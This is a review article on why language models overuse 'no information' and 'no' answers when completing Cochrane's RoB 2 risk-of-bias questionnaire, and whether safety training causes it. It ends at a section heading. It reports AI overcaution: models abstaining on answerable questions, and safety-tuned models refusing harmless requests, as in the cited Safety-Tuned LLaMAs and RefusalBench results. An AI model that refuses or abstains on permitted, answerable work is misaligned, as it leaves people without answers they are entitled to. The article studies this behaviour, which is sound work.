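# Why language models answer "no information" or "probably no" too often in structured judgement tasks, and whether stronger models abstain more

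## How a structured judgement tool turns answers into a verdict

A structured judgement tool is a questionnaire that experts use to reach verdicts consistently. Its designers fix the questions and the permitted answers, and supply rules for combining the answers. Some of the best-known tools come from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a medical question and weigh their results. Reviewers have to decide how far to trust each trial. For randomised trials, Cochrane recommends RoB 2, the second version of its risk-of-bias tool.

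Completing RoB 2 takes a trained reviewer half an hour or more per trial report, and researchers have tried giving the work to large language models. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' answers with those of expert raters. The strongest models tended to choose "no information" too often, and the researchers thought this might reflect caution acquired in "safety and alignment training". It is also possible that simply offering an "unknown" answer leads models to use it, that the models lacked evidence the experts had, or that the experts' answers were unreliable.

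### Risk of bias and the five domains

Researchers running a randomised trial assign participants to treatments by chance and then compare the groups. Chance assignment gives the groups the same prognosis on average, so a later difference between them is evidence about the treatments. Mistakes in running or reporting the trial can distort the comparison. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the tool, defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large and flawless randomised trial would show. Nobody has run that flawless trial, so an assessor cannot measure the bias directly and instead judges whether the methods left a risk of error large enough to matter.

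Each judgement applies to one numerical result, so results from the same trial can receive different judgements. Cochrane's question-and-answer page for reviewers, *About Risk of Bias 2 (RoB 2)*, gives an example in which the result for deaths at the end of treatment has a low risk of bias, but the result for deaths at two years has a high risk because the trial has lost many participants by then.

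Assessors look for bias in five domains, all of them compulsory:

- The randomisation process. Staff who can read the next assignment on a bulletin board, a case that Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, describe, can delay a patient's entry until the treatment they prefer comes up.
- Deviations from the intended interventions. People who learn that they are in the comparison group may seek out the treatment elsewhere.
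- Missing outcome data. In schizophrenia trials, patients whose symptoms continue are more likely to drop out, which makes the remaining patients look healthier than the whole group.
- Measurement of the outcome. A patient who knows that she had the new treatment may report less pain than she feels.
- Selection of the reported result. Researchers who measured pain on several scales may publish only the most favourable one.

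### The 22 signalling questions

Within each domain, the assessor answers three to seven signalling questions, which are fixed factual questions whose answers feed a rule that yields a judgement. *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) lists 22 of them for reviews of the effect of assigning people to a treatment, whether or not they take it. Reviews of the effect of adhering to the treatment have a different second domain and 21 questions in all. An asterisk marks a question that arises only after certain answers to earlier ones.

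| No. | Question, in brief | "Yes" points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Was the allocation sequence random? | lower risk |
| 1.2 | Did the sequence stay hidden until participants had enrolled? | lower risk |
| 1.3 | Do differences between the groups at the start suggest faulty randomisation? | higher risk |
| 2.1 | Did participants know which treatment they had? | higher risk |
| 2.2 | Did carers and treatment staff know? | higher risk |
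| 2.3* | Did the trial setting cause departures from the planned treatment? | higher risk |
| 2.4* | Were the departures likely to affect the outcome? | higher risk |
| 2.5* | Were the departures balanced between the groups? | lower risk |
| 2.6 | Did the analysis suit the effect of assignment? | lower risk |
| 2.7* | Could analysing people in the wrong group have changed the result much? | higher risk |
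| 3.1 | Were there outcome data for all or nearly all participants? | lower risk |
| 3.2* | Is there evidence that missing data did not bias the result? | lower risk |
| 3.3* | Could the absence of an outcome depend on its true value? | higher risk |
| 3.4* | Is it likely that it did? | higher risk |
| 4.1 | Was the method of measurement inappropriate? | higher risk |
| 4.2 | Could measurement have differed between the groups? | higher risk |
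| 4.3* | Did those assessing the outcome know who had which treatment? | higher risk |
| 4.4* | Could that knowledge have influenced them? | higher risk |
| 4.5* | Is it likely that it did? | higher risk |
| 5.1 | Did the analysis follow a plan made before the researchers saw unblinded outcome data? | lower risk |
| 5.2 | Did the researchers probably pick this result from several measurements? | higher risk |
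| 5.3 | Did they probably pick it from several analyses? | higher risk |

An algorithm converts the answers in each domain into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall judgement on the result is generally the worst of the domain judgements. Reviewers may override both the domain judgements and the overall judgement.

### The five answers

The assessor can answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information" (NI). Only question 3.2 lacks the NI option. A plain "yes" or "no" normally rests on firm evidence, and a "probably" on the assessor's own judgement. The tool treats "probably yes" the same as "yes" and "probably no" the same as "no" when it produces the verdict, so Chintalapati and colleagues merged each pair when they scored the language models. Where the expert had answered "no", they counted "probably no" as correct and NI as wrong.

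The same answer can suggest less risk on one question and more on another. On question 1.1, "yes" is reassuring because it means the researchers used, for example, a computer-generated list or a coin toss. "Probably no" means the assessor suspects a predictable sequence, such as one based on dates of birth. On question 2.1, "yes" is a warning because participants who know their treatment may behave differently, while "probably no" means they were probably unaware of it, perhaps because the comparison group took a matching placebo.

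The questions are worded so that "yes" is reassuring on seven of the 22 and worrying on the other fifteen. If every question were asked, a rater who answered "probably no" regardless of the question would give the reassuring answer about twice as often as the worrying one. An answer is conservative if it leans towards missing information or higher risk, so "probably no" is conservative on question 1.1 but leans towards lower risk on 2.1. The number of "probably no" answers alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is cautious.

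Other tools use the same five answers. Cochrane lists them for ROBINS-I, which covers non-randomised studies of treatments. *Prediction Models for Prognosis of Cervical Cancer* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used them in PROBAST, which covers prediction models. *ROBIS* (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) adopted them for judging systematic reviews, with every question worded so that "yes" is reassuring. Designers can also leave out the NI option. For every item but the last, the manual for ROBUST-RCT, a newer tool for randomised trials (McMaster University, 2025), offers four answers on whether the researchers put a safeguard in place, from "definitely yes" to "definitely no".

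### When "no information" is the right answer

Sterne and colleagues note that reviewers who used the first version of Cochrane's tool often judged the risk of bias "unclear". The full RoB 2 guidance by Higgins and colleagues allows reviewers to answer "no information" (NI) only when the report gives too little detail to support even a "probably" and the circumstances of the trial make it "unreasonable to respond 'Probably yes' or 'Probably no'". Missing detail meets only the first condition, so it is not enough on its own to justify an NI answer.

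Their example is a large trial run by an experienced clinical trials unit and published in a journal with strict word limits. If the paper does not describe how the researchers generated the random sequence, the omission "is likely to result in a response of 'Probably yes'" to question 1.1. The word limit is a more likely explanation for the omission than a bad method. But if the same team used non-random sequences in other trials of the period, an assessor may suppose that it did so again. The same guidance prescribes NI for question 1.1 when the assessor has only a statement that the study was randomised. The cases differ in whether the assessor knows who ran the trial and where it was published.

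Cochrane's reviewers reason like this. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) reproduces a reviewer's note on a paper that mentioned randomisation but not allocation concealment. The reviewer assumed concealment was done properly because an experienced investigator and trial network had run the study, and attributed the omission to the word count.

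For some questions, Cochrane accepts more than one answer. If a paper's only information on blinding is the phrase "double-blind", reviewers should judge from the trial whether to answer "probably yes" or "probably no" to questions 2.1 and 2.2. For question 4.3, they can answer NI or assume that the outcome assessors knew which treatment participants received. If reviewers can't find an analysis plan, they can answer NI or "probably no" to question 5.1, or even "probably yes" if the plan's likely content is obvious. A rater who chooses NI where Cochrane allows it follows the guidance, but the answer will count as an error when compared with an expert's different choice.

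The effect of an NI answer also depends on the question. If the question is about signs of a problem, NI has the same effect as finding none. If it is about something that any trial report should contain, NI counts against the trial. For example, when a report doesn't give the number of missing outcomes, answering NI to question 3.1 usually leads to a judgement of high risk.

### Abstaining and telling cases apart

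Abstention means declining to commit to an answer, by choosing "no information" or "unknown" or by saying "I don't know". Over-abstention means abstaining on a question the rater could have answered from the material given. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* contains a clear case. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly extracted a statement that an independent psychologist had generated the randomisation list with Excel's random-number function, but then answered NI to question 1.1.

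The abstention rate is the share of all questions on which a rater abstains, rightly or wrongly. Abstention recall is the share of truly unanswerable questions on which the rater abstains. Neither figure alone reveals whether a rater is bad at recognising unanswerable questions or merely quick to abstain. Here are invented counts for two raters who each face 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions:

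| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable questions | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Abstains on answerable questions | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Abstention rate | 65% | 35% |
| Right decisions on whether to abstain | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |

The two raters differ in response bias, which is a rater's general tendency to favour one answer whatever the case (this is separate from bias in the trial). They have the same discriminability, which is how well a rater's answers separate cases that differ. Let H be the share of unanswerable questions on which a rater abstains, F the same share for answerable questions, and z(p) the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. Psychologists calculate discriminability as d′ = z(H) − z(F) and response bias as c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Both raters have a d′ of about 1.53, but c is −0.51 for A, which tends to abstain,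 and +0.51 for B, which tends to answer.

The two look equally accurate only because half of the questions are unanswerable. If just 20 of the 200 were, and each rater kept the same habits, A would make the right decision 126 times and B 174 times. A would seem much worse, although A separates answerable from unanswerable questions exactly as well as B. A only needs a higher threshold for abstaining. In a real study, researchers score a model against human experts' answers, called reference answers. They also use these to determine which questions count as answerable, so an error in the reference answers would also change the model's apparent lean toward answering or abstaining.

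### How developers train language models

A lean like A's could come from training. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, and all later training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model to imitate good replies to example requests. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative replies, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct.

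Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid unsupported claims. Developers can do this with example replies, preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Chintalapati and colleagues did not define the "safety and alignment training" they suspected. Post-training unrelated to safety could also make a model cautious, for example if it penalised wrong guesses on ordinary factual questions more heavily than abstentions.

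## What language models answered in risk-of-bias assessments

Chintalapati and colleagues compared four language models with expert raters, and an appendix to their paper counts each model's right and wrong answers. By those counts, three models chose "no information" (NI) more often than the experts did and "no" less often. The fourth and oldest overused "no" but almost never chose NI. The paper describes the models as overusing both NI and "no" or "probably no", but no single model overused both. Other researchers have tested older and newer models on RoB 2, and some of those models erred towards lower risk.

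### The ROBOTO2 test

ROBOTO2 is a web tool in which a reviewer uploads a trial report, software picks out relevant paragraphs, and a language model proposes an answer to each signalling question with a short explanation. The reviewer can accept or change the answer. To test the models' answers, Chintalapati and colleagues used assessments from a project on the quality of child-health trials published between 1991 and 2020. Five raters, all with graduate degrees in health-related subjects and experience of systematic reviews, assessed 521 trial reports.

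The raters completed 245 of these assessments by hand, using Cochrane's spreadsheet. For the other 276, they started from answers suggested by GPT-3.5 and replaced 42% of them. The researchers compared the models only with the 245 manual assessments. In these, the raters answered 4,403 signalling questions and skipped any that the tool's rules made unnecessary. They also recorded a supporting passage from the report for 442 of their answers.

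The four models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Each prompt covered one signalling question. It told the model that it was an expert scientific researcher, listed the five permitted answers and instructed it to answer from the text supplied. It then gave the question and explained when to choose each answer, adapting Cochrane's guidance. Cochrane doesn't explain some of the answers, and the researchers had noticed that this could bias models towards the ones it does explain, so they wrote the missing explanations. For question 1.1, the prompt included both Cochrane's rule for answering "no information" and the exception for an experienced trials unit writing under a word limit.

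The prompt ended with text from the trial report. In some runs this was the passage the rater had recorded. In others it was the one, three or five paragraphs that a search program ranked most similar to the question, or the full paper, which was too long for GPT-3.5. The model returned an answer and a reason for it.

With the "probably" answers merged into "yes" and "no", the researchers scored three classes of answer. They reported F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of a model's uses of an answer that match the experts, and recall is the share of the experts' uses that the model matches. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a perfect model scores 1. These are the scores pooled over all questions:

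| Model | Rater's passage | 1 paragraph | 3 paragraphs | 5 paragraphs | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in every setting, and all the models except GPT-3.5 generally did better when given more of the paper. The column for the rater's passage covers only questions for which a rater had recorded a passage, so it isn't directly comparable with the other columns. Adding one worked example of each answer to the single-paragraph prompt made almost no difference.

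The best-scoring model differed by domain. With the full paper, Llama scored 0.88 on the randomisation process, ahead of Claude (0.81) and GPT-4o (0.80). On selection of the reported result, where an assessor often needs documents other than the trial report, Llama scored 0.32, against 0.77 for Claude and 0.66 for GPT-4o. Claude's pooled score of 0.71 is lower than its lowest domain score, 0.77. That would be impossible if the pooled and domain scores were calculated from the same answers in the same way, and the paper does not explain the difference. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking the models than for measuring how often each was right.

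### How often each model chose each answer

For each model and each answer, the appendix lists how often both the model and the experts chose that answer, how often only the model did and how often only the experts did. These counts show which wrong answers a model gives, which an F1 score does not. Adding the first count to the second gives the number of times the model chose the answer, and adding the first to the third gives the number of times the experts chose it.

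GPT-4o, for example, answered "no information" (NI) 167.5 times, while the experts chose it 91.4 times on the same questions. The two agreed on NI 61.9 times. GPT-4o also chose NI 71.1 times where the experts had answered "no" and 34.5 times where they had answered "yes". Where the experts had chosen NI, GPT-4o answered "no" 14.3 times and "yes" 15.2 times. The counts have decimals because Chintalapati and colleagues normalised them and averaged them over run configurations. The totals below are sums computed from their table.

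| Model | NI: model / experts | "No": model / experts | "Yes": model / experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6.2 / 92.0 | 180.2 / 160.6 | 167.3 / 101.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.7 / 79.1 | 115.6 / 130.0 | 91.7 / 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 120.4 / 91.5 | 134.0 / 158.7 | 95.3 / 99.5 |
| GPT-4o | 167.5 / 91.4 | 85.2 / 158.2 | 96.2 / 99.3 |

GPT-4o chose "no information" (NI) 83% more often than the experts, Claude 32% more often and Llama 8% more often. All three chose "no" less often than the experts. Only GPT-3.5 chose "no" more often, by 12%, but it also chose "yes" 65% more often. It had no particular preference for "no", since it answered "yes" or "no" to nearly every question, including those for which the experts had chosen NI.

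The tendencies to answer NI and to answer "no" therefore appeared in different models. By Chintalapati and colleagues' counts, GPT-4o answered "no" less often than any other model and about half as often as the experts, although they wrote that it was more likely than the other models to answer NI or "no". They suggested safety training as a possible cause of both tendencies.

When GPT-4o, Claude and Llama wrongly chose NI, the experts' answer was "no" in 61% to 67% of cases. For Claude, this is because "no" was the experts' most common answer. It replaced 27% of their "no" answers with NI, and the same share of their "yes" answers. GPT-4o replaced "no" answers more often than "yes" answers (45% against 35%), and Llama did too, by a smaller margin (28% against 23%). "No" is the reassuring answer on most signalling questions, so many of the "no" answers the models replaced were probably findings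 that a trial did not have a particular problem. This can't be confirmed from the appendix, which does not break the counts down by question.

Overall accuracy does not reflect these differences. In the same averaged counts, Claude matched the experts on 61% of questions, and the other three models matched them on 49% to 52%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were about equally accurate, although GPT-3.5 abstained on 2% of questions and GPT-4o on 48%.

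If we treat the questions on which the experts chose NI as unanswerable, we can also use the counts to separate response bias from discriminability. In this table, c is positive when a model tends to answer and negative when it tends to abstain.

| Model | Abstention rate | Abstained where experts chose NI | Abstained where experts answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.06 | 2.09 |
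| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 38% | 26% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 55% | 27% | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 68% | 41% | 0.69 | −0.12 |

GPT-4o and Claude were about equally good at telling answerable from unanswerable questions. GPT-4o had a lower threshold for abstaining and was the only model with a response bias toward abstaining, though the bias was slight.

Claude gave too many NI answers even though its c was positive, because the experts answered nearly three times as many questions as they marked NI. Claude wrongly abstained on 27% of the questions they had answered (69.9 questions) and failed to abstain on 45% of those they had marked NI (41.0 questions). A model that is poor at recognising missing information can overuse NI in this way without any general tendency to abstain. All four models were poor at recognising it, with the highest d′ less than half the 1.53 of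 the two invented raters described earlier.

These figures are approximate because the averages combine runs that gave the models very different amounts of text. NI may be the correct answer for a model given only one paragraph, even if the rest of the paper contains the information. The mix of runs also differed between models, since GPT-3.5 was never given a full paper.

### Other tests of models from 2023 and 2024

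Other models of GPT-3.5's time were also reluctant to abstain. Šuster, Baldwin and Verspoor (2024), in *Automating risk-of-bias assessment with generative AI*, tested ChatGPT, the general-purpose model Flan-T5 XL and two medical models, Meditron-70B and Med42-70B. They used about 6,000 RoB 2 judgements from 218 studies, 71% of them "low risk". The models either gave the judgement directly or answered the signalling questions, from which the RoB 2 algorithm produced the judgement. With both methods, F1 for separating low risk from everything else was about 0.5, no better than trivial baselines. Under the heading "Overconfidence", they noted that the models were "reluctant to output 'No information'". They had experts' answers to the signalling questions for only nine studies, so this is an observation and not a measured error rate.

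The same model can behave differently from one question to the next. *RoBuster* (2026) presents a collection of physiotherapy trials in which experts marked the passages relevant to each signalling question. It also tested GPT-3.5 on ten of the trials through ChatPDF, a service for asking questions about documents. The prompts did not list the permitted answers. When GPT-3.5 wrote that a paper gave no information on some point, the study counted this as NI.

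On question 3.3, which asks whether the absence of an outcome could depend on its true value, GPT-3.5 answered "no information" for nine of the ten trials and agreed with the expert on three. Trial reports rarely discuss this directly, so an assessor has to think about why participants might have dropped out. On questions 3.1 and 3.2, which also concern missing data, GPT-3.5 was sometimes more lenient than the experts. In one trial, five of 104 participants (4.8%) had withdrawn. GPT-3.5 judged the data nearly complete. The expert disagreed, applying a rule that no more than 5% could be missing, but on those numbers the rule supports GPT-3.5's answer.

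Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, erred towards low risk. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) asked it for domain and overall judgements on 100 trials and compared its answers with the judgements in Cochrane reviews. They gave it each trial's paper and, where one existed, a condensed protocol or registry entry. Their prompt included the RoB 2 instructions but not the tool's name, to make it harder for the model to recall published assessments from its training data. They ran each prompt three times and took the most frequent judgement.

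Claude 2 agreed with the Cochrane authors on 41% of overall judgements and on at most 71% of judgements in any single domain. It rarely chose "high risk". In 18 cases, one judged a domain "high risk" and the other "low risk", and Claude 2 chose "low risk" in 16 of them. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues rechecked all 18 against the trial reports. They agreed with the Cochrane authors in six cases and with Claude 2 in none, and would have chosen "some concerns" in the other twelve.

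Claude 2's mistakes on randomisation often came from assuming that researchers had properly concealed the allocation sequence when the Cochrane reviewers had criticised the lack of concealment or of information about it. This is the opposite of over-abstention. Claude 2 was also stricter than the reviewers on some trials without blinding, choosing "some concerns" where they thought departures from the planned treatment were unlikely. Claude 3 Opus, released days after the main test, reached 45% agreement on the overall judgement.

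Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared its answers on 40 trials with those of three reviewers who, like the model, used only the main text of each report. It matched them on 83.2% of signalling questions on average, excluding two questions that had almost no usable answers. Its wrong NI on a randomisation list made with Excel came from this test. While developing the prompt, the researchers removed the answer "not applicable", meant for questions that earlier answers rule out, because the model overused it. When the model gave domain judgements directly, it sometimes ignored the RoB 2 algorithm and tended to choose "some concerns".

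Some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors were in the opposite direction. On question 2.3, about departures from the planned treatment, it sometimes wrongly answered "no", which points to a lower risk of bias, and then left the two follow-up questions blank. The study reports accuracy for each question but not the total number of "no information" answers, so we can't tell whether the model abstained more than the reviewers overall.

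The evidence on GPT-4o outside the ROBOTO2 test is less clear. Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, used it to assess 84 trials, 60 of them from one Cochrane review of exercise for Parkinson's disease. According to the labels on her main table, GPT-4o rated 40 trials "high risk" and the Cochrane reviewers rated 27 that way, with 21 in common. Those counts give a sensitivity of 78% (21 of 27), but she reports 53% (21 of 40), which is correct only if the labels are swapped. If they are, GPT-4o rated fewer trials high risk than the reviewers did. Her text follows the labels, but the contradiction leaves it uncertain whether GPT-4o was stricter or more lenient than the reviewers.

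*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* describes a test in which GPT-4o was given only the methods text of 75 trials, one from each of 75 Cochrane reviews. The researchers aimed to measure how often GPT-4o agreed with the reviews on the overall judgement and on randomisation, and how often it agreed with itself. Such agreement rates do not show whether a model errs towards higher or lower risk.

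### Reasoning models and the two meanings of "conservative"

Two groups have tested OpenAI's reasoning models from 2025. Both call their model conservative, but they mean opposite things.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) had o3-mini-high assess each of 29 trials from eleven Cochrane reviews twice. The model answered the signalling questions with the usual five options, but the researchers reported only the resulting judgements. They grouped "some concerns" with "high risk" and compared the model's judgements with those of the Cochrane authors. A false alarm is a domain that the model placed in this combined group and the Cochrane authors rated "low risk", and a miss is the reverse.

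| Domain | False alarms, first run / second run | Misses, first run / second run |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 9 / 9 | 2 / 2 |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 5 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Missing outcome data | 5 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Selection of the reported result | 6 / 6 | 3 / 3 |
| Total | 27 / 21 | 12 / 14 |

Lai and colleagues saw "a conservative tendency in identifying a high ROB" (risk of bias), meaning that the model tended not to flag risk. They based this on average sensitivity and specificity across the domains. Sensitivity, the share of risky domains that the model flagged, was 61% in the first run and 53% in the second. Specificity, the share of low-risk domains that it did not flag, was 76% and then 81%.

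In total, though, the model leaned towards higher risk. The Cochrane authors flagged 31 of the 145 domain judgements, while the model flagged 46 in the first run and 38 in the second. This is compatible with the percentages because the other 114 domains were low risk, so even a fairly low rate of false alarms among them produces more errors than a high rate of misses among the 31. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave too many NI answers in the ROBOTO2 test for the same reason. The lean towards higher risk was stronger for whole trials, with nine false alarms and one miss over the two runs.

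Lai and colleagues also examined the 74 disagreements behind these totals. In 55 of them, the model had found the same facts as the Cochrane authors but judged them differently. On randomisation, it tended to choose "some concerns" when a report lacked a term such as "allocation concealment", whereas the human reviewers inferred low risk from a phrase like "centralized randomization". This is close to over-abstention, since the report contained enough to support an answer. But without the answers to the signalling questions, it is unclear how often the model chose NI and how often it chose "no" or "probably no".

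Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, use "conservative" to mean harsher. They tested the larger model o3 on 50 trials, each from a different published meta-analysis, and compared its judgements with those of their own three-reviewer panel and those of the original meta-analysts. The panel had not seen the meta-analysts' judgements. The model rated 34% of trials "high risk", the panel 22% and the meta-analysts 12%.

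o3 appears harsher when compared with the original authors than when compared with the panel. In the trial-by-trial results, o3 rated 12 trials "low risk" overall, the panel 15 and the original authors 28, so most of the gap between o3 and the original authors also exists between the panel and the original authors. o3 rated seven trials high risk that the original authors had rated low risk, and none the other way round. o3 and the panel had four such extreme disagreements, two in each direction, and their average difference in severity was not statistically significant.

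Gandhi and colleagues suspect that their own prompt was the main reason for the harsher ratings. They instructed o3 to judge strictly from what the paper reported, without extrapolating, whereas RoB 2 requires some extrapolation from a trial's circumstances. The prompt may also have discouraged o3 from searching the web for trial registrations, which the human panel looked up. They did not try a different prompt, so they could not separate the prompt's effect from o3's own tendencies.

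### Models from late 2025 and 2026

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, mainly examined whether models followed RoB 2's rules. It tested ten models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 626 RoB 2 assessments of results from 201 trials. For each assessment, a model answered all 22 signalling questions, with "not applicable" as a sixth option, and gave its own domain and overall judgements.

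The newer models rarely misused "not applicable", the option that had caused trouble with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were supposed to choose it when, and only when, their earlier answers ruled a question out. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed this rule 98.9% of the time, GPT 5.1 98.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 97.2%. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also in the ROBOTO2 test, followed it only 68.2% of the time.

The models were less good at drawing conclusions from their own answers. Huang and colleagues applied the RoB 2 algorithm to each model's answers and checked whether the result matched the model's own domain judgement. The two matched in 87.6% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 79% for both GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three were least consistent on deviations from the intended interventions, the domain with the most questions. Only 45% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessments had no inconsistencies, and this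 was the best result of the ten models.

A separate test used the first version of Cochrane's tool, for which experts had quoted the sentences behind their judgements. When a model found nearly the same text as the experts, it still reached a different judgement in 19% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 27% for GPT 5.1.

The consistency scores compare a model's RoB 2 answers with one another, not with the experts' answers. A model could answer NI wherever the tool allows and still score perfectly, as long as it skipped the right questions and derived its judgements correctly. High consistency scores therefore do not show that the newer models have stopped overusing NI.

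## The case that safety training makes models too cautious

In an appendix, Chintalapati and colleagues suggested that the models' overuse of "no information" (NI) "could stem from safety mechanisms learned during model post-training", but they did not test this. A test would have needed something like the same model with and without safety training, and they used only finished chat models.

According to the appendix, the stronger models tended to choose NI on questions that require interpreting numbers, such as dropout rates, or knowing current good practice in the field. These questions are harder than most but no more dangerous, which suggests a cause other than safety training.

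### How a habit of refusing could turn into "no information"

Chintalapati and colleagues did not describe a mechanism. For a habit of refusing to produce the NI answers, four things would have to happen:

1. In post-training, the model earns better scores for refusing or hedging when a mistaken answer could harm someone.
2. The habit spreads to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic.
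3. A question about a medical trial resembles a request for medical advice, where mistakes can hurt patients.
4. The RoB 2 prompt does not offer refusal as an answer. NI comes closest, so the model chooses it.

The part of safety training that discourages unsupported claims could also make models too cautious, even if medical questions do not resemble dangerous ones. A model that has learned not to assert anything without evidence might answer NI whenever a report does not state a fact outright. It would then rarely answer "probably yes" based on a trial's circumstances, although RoB 2 permits this.

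### Refusals of harmless requests

The first two steps have experimental support. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples, each a harmful request paired with a safe reply, usually a refusal. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model's replies to harmful requests much less harmful. With 2,000, about 9% of the training set, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers varied only the safety examples, so this is good evidence that safety training can cause over-refusal.

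The over-caution did not affect every kind of question. Bianchi and colleagues also tested the models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, which is much closer to RoB 2. Accuracy was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. BoolQ has no "unknown" option, so the models could not abstain, but if they had become much more likely to answer "no", their accuracy would probably have fallen.

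Current models still differ widely in how often they refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three, which posed the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a closely regulated pathogen or a toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The paper also cites OR-Bench, an earlier benchmark of 32 models, in which models with stronger safety alignment refused harmless requests more often.

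However, a high refusal rate does not always reflect what a model learned in training. Anthropic's models were especially likely to refuse, and 99.8% of their refusals fell under a single safety-policy code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals depend on how users access the models, not on the weights set by training. A filter that blocks a request before the model answers could not make the model choose NI on a signalling question.

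### Refusals of medical questions

The third step has much weaker support. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, counted outright refusals among 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions overall, mainly in Swahili and Zulu, and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. GPT-4o overused NI the most in the ROBOTO2 test, where the trial reports and questions were in English. Its NI answers are therefore unlikely to come from a general tendency to refuse medical questions.

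*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes a test closer to risk-of-bias work, in which models answered medical questions from evidence that the researchers had made counterfactual. A judge model found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers, and its decisions looked reasonable when the researchers checked 100 cases by hand. Models often followed the evidence they were given, even when it was misleading. When they were given none, they usually kept to the required answer format and answered anyway, even when the question was potentially hazardous. A safety habit of abstaining when evidence is missing should have led them to decline instead.

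Both studies counted only answers that avoided the question, but a model can be cautious without refusing. In the RefusalBench test, for example, nine of 18 frontier models gave hedged, partial help on the most dangerous prompts. The medical results are therefore stronger evidence against the four-step route than against the shorter one, in which a model avoids unsupported claims.

### Moral dilemmas and the effect of chat training

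Some of the strongest evidence that post-training can make answers more cautious comes from moral psychology. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people in four studies. Dolan (2025) describes the designs in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first study, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did. They also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded to reverse what "no" meant.

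The third study used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. The researchers asked about both each action and its opposite, so a consistent respondent would show no lean towards "yes" or "no". According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average gap between the two answers was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

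In the fourth study, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. The version tuned for chat strongly favoured both inaction and "no". The base model did neither, nor did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that "efforts to align the model for chatbot applications" had induced the biases.

This comparison supports the idea that post-training can create a bias that the base model lacks. Centaur's results also suggest that the content of the training matters, since further training did not always produce the biases. But chat tuning also includes training unrelated to safety, which could have caused the biases. Separating these effects requires comparing checkpoints from one model's training.

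### The lean towards "no" in other yes/no questions

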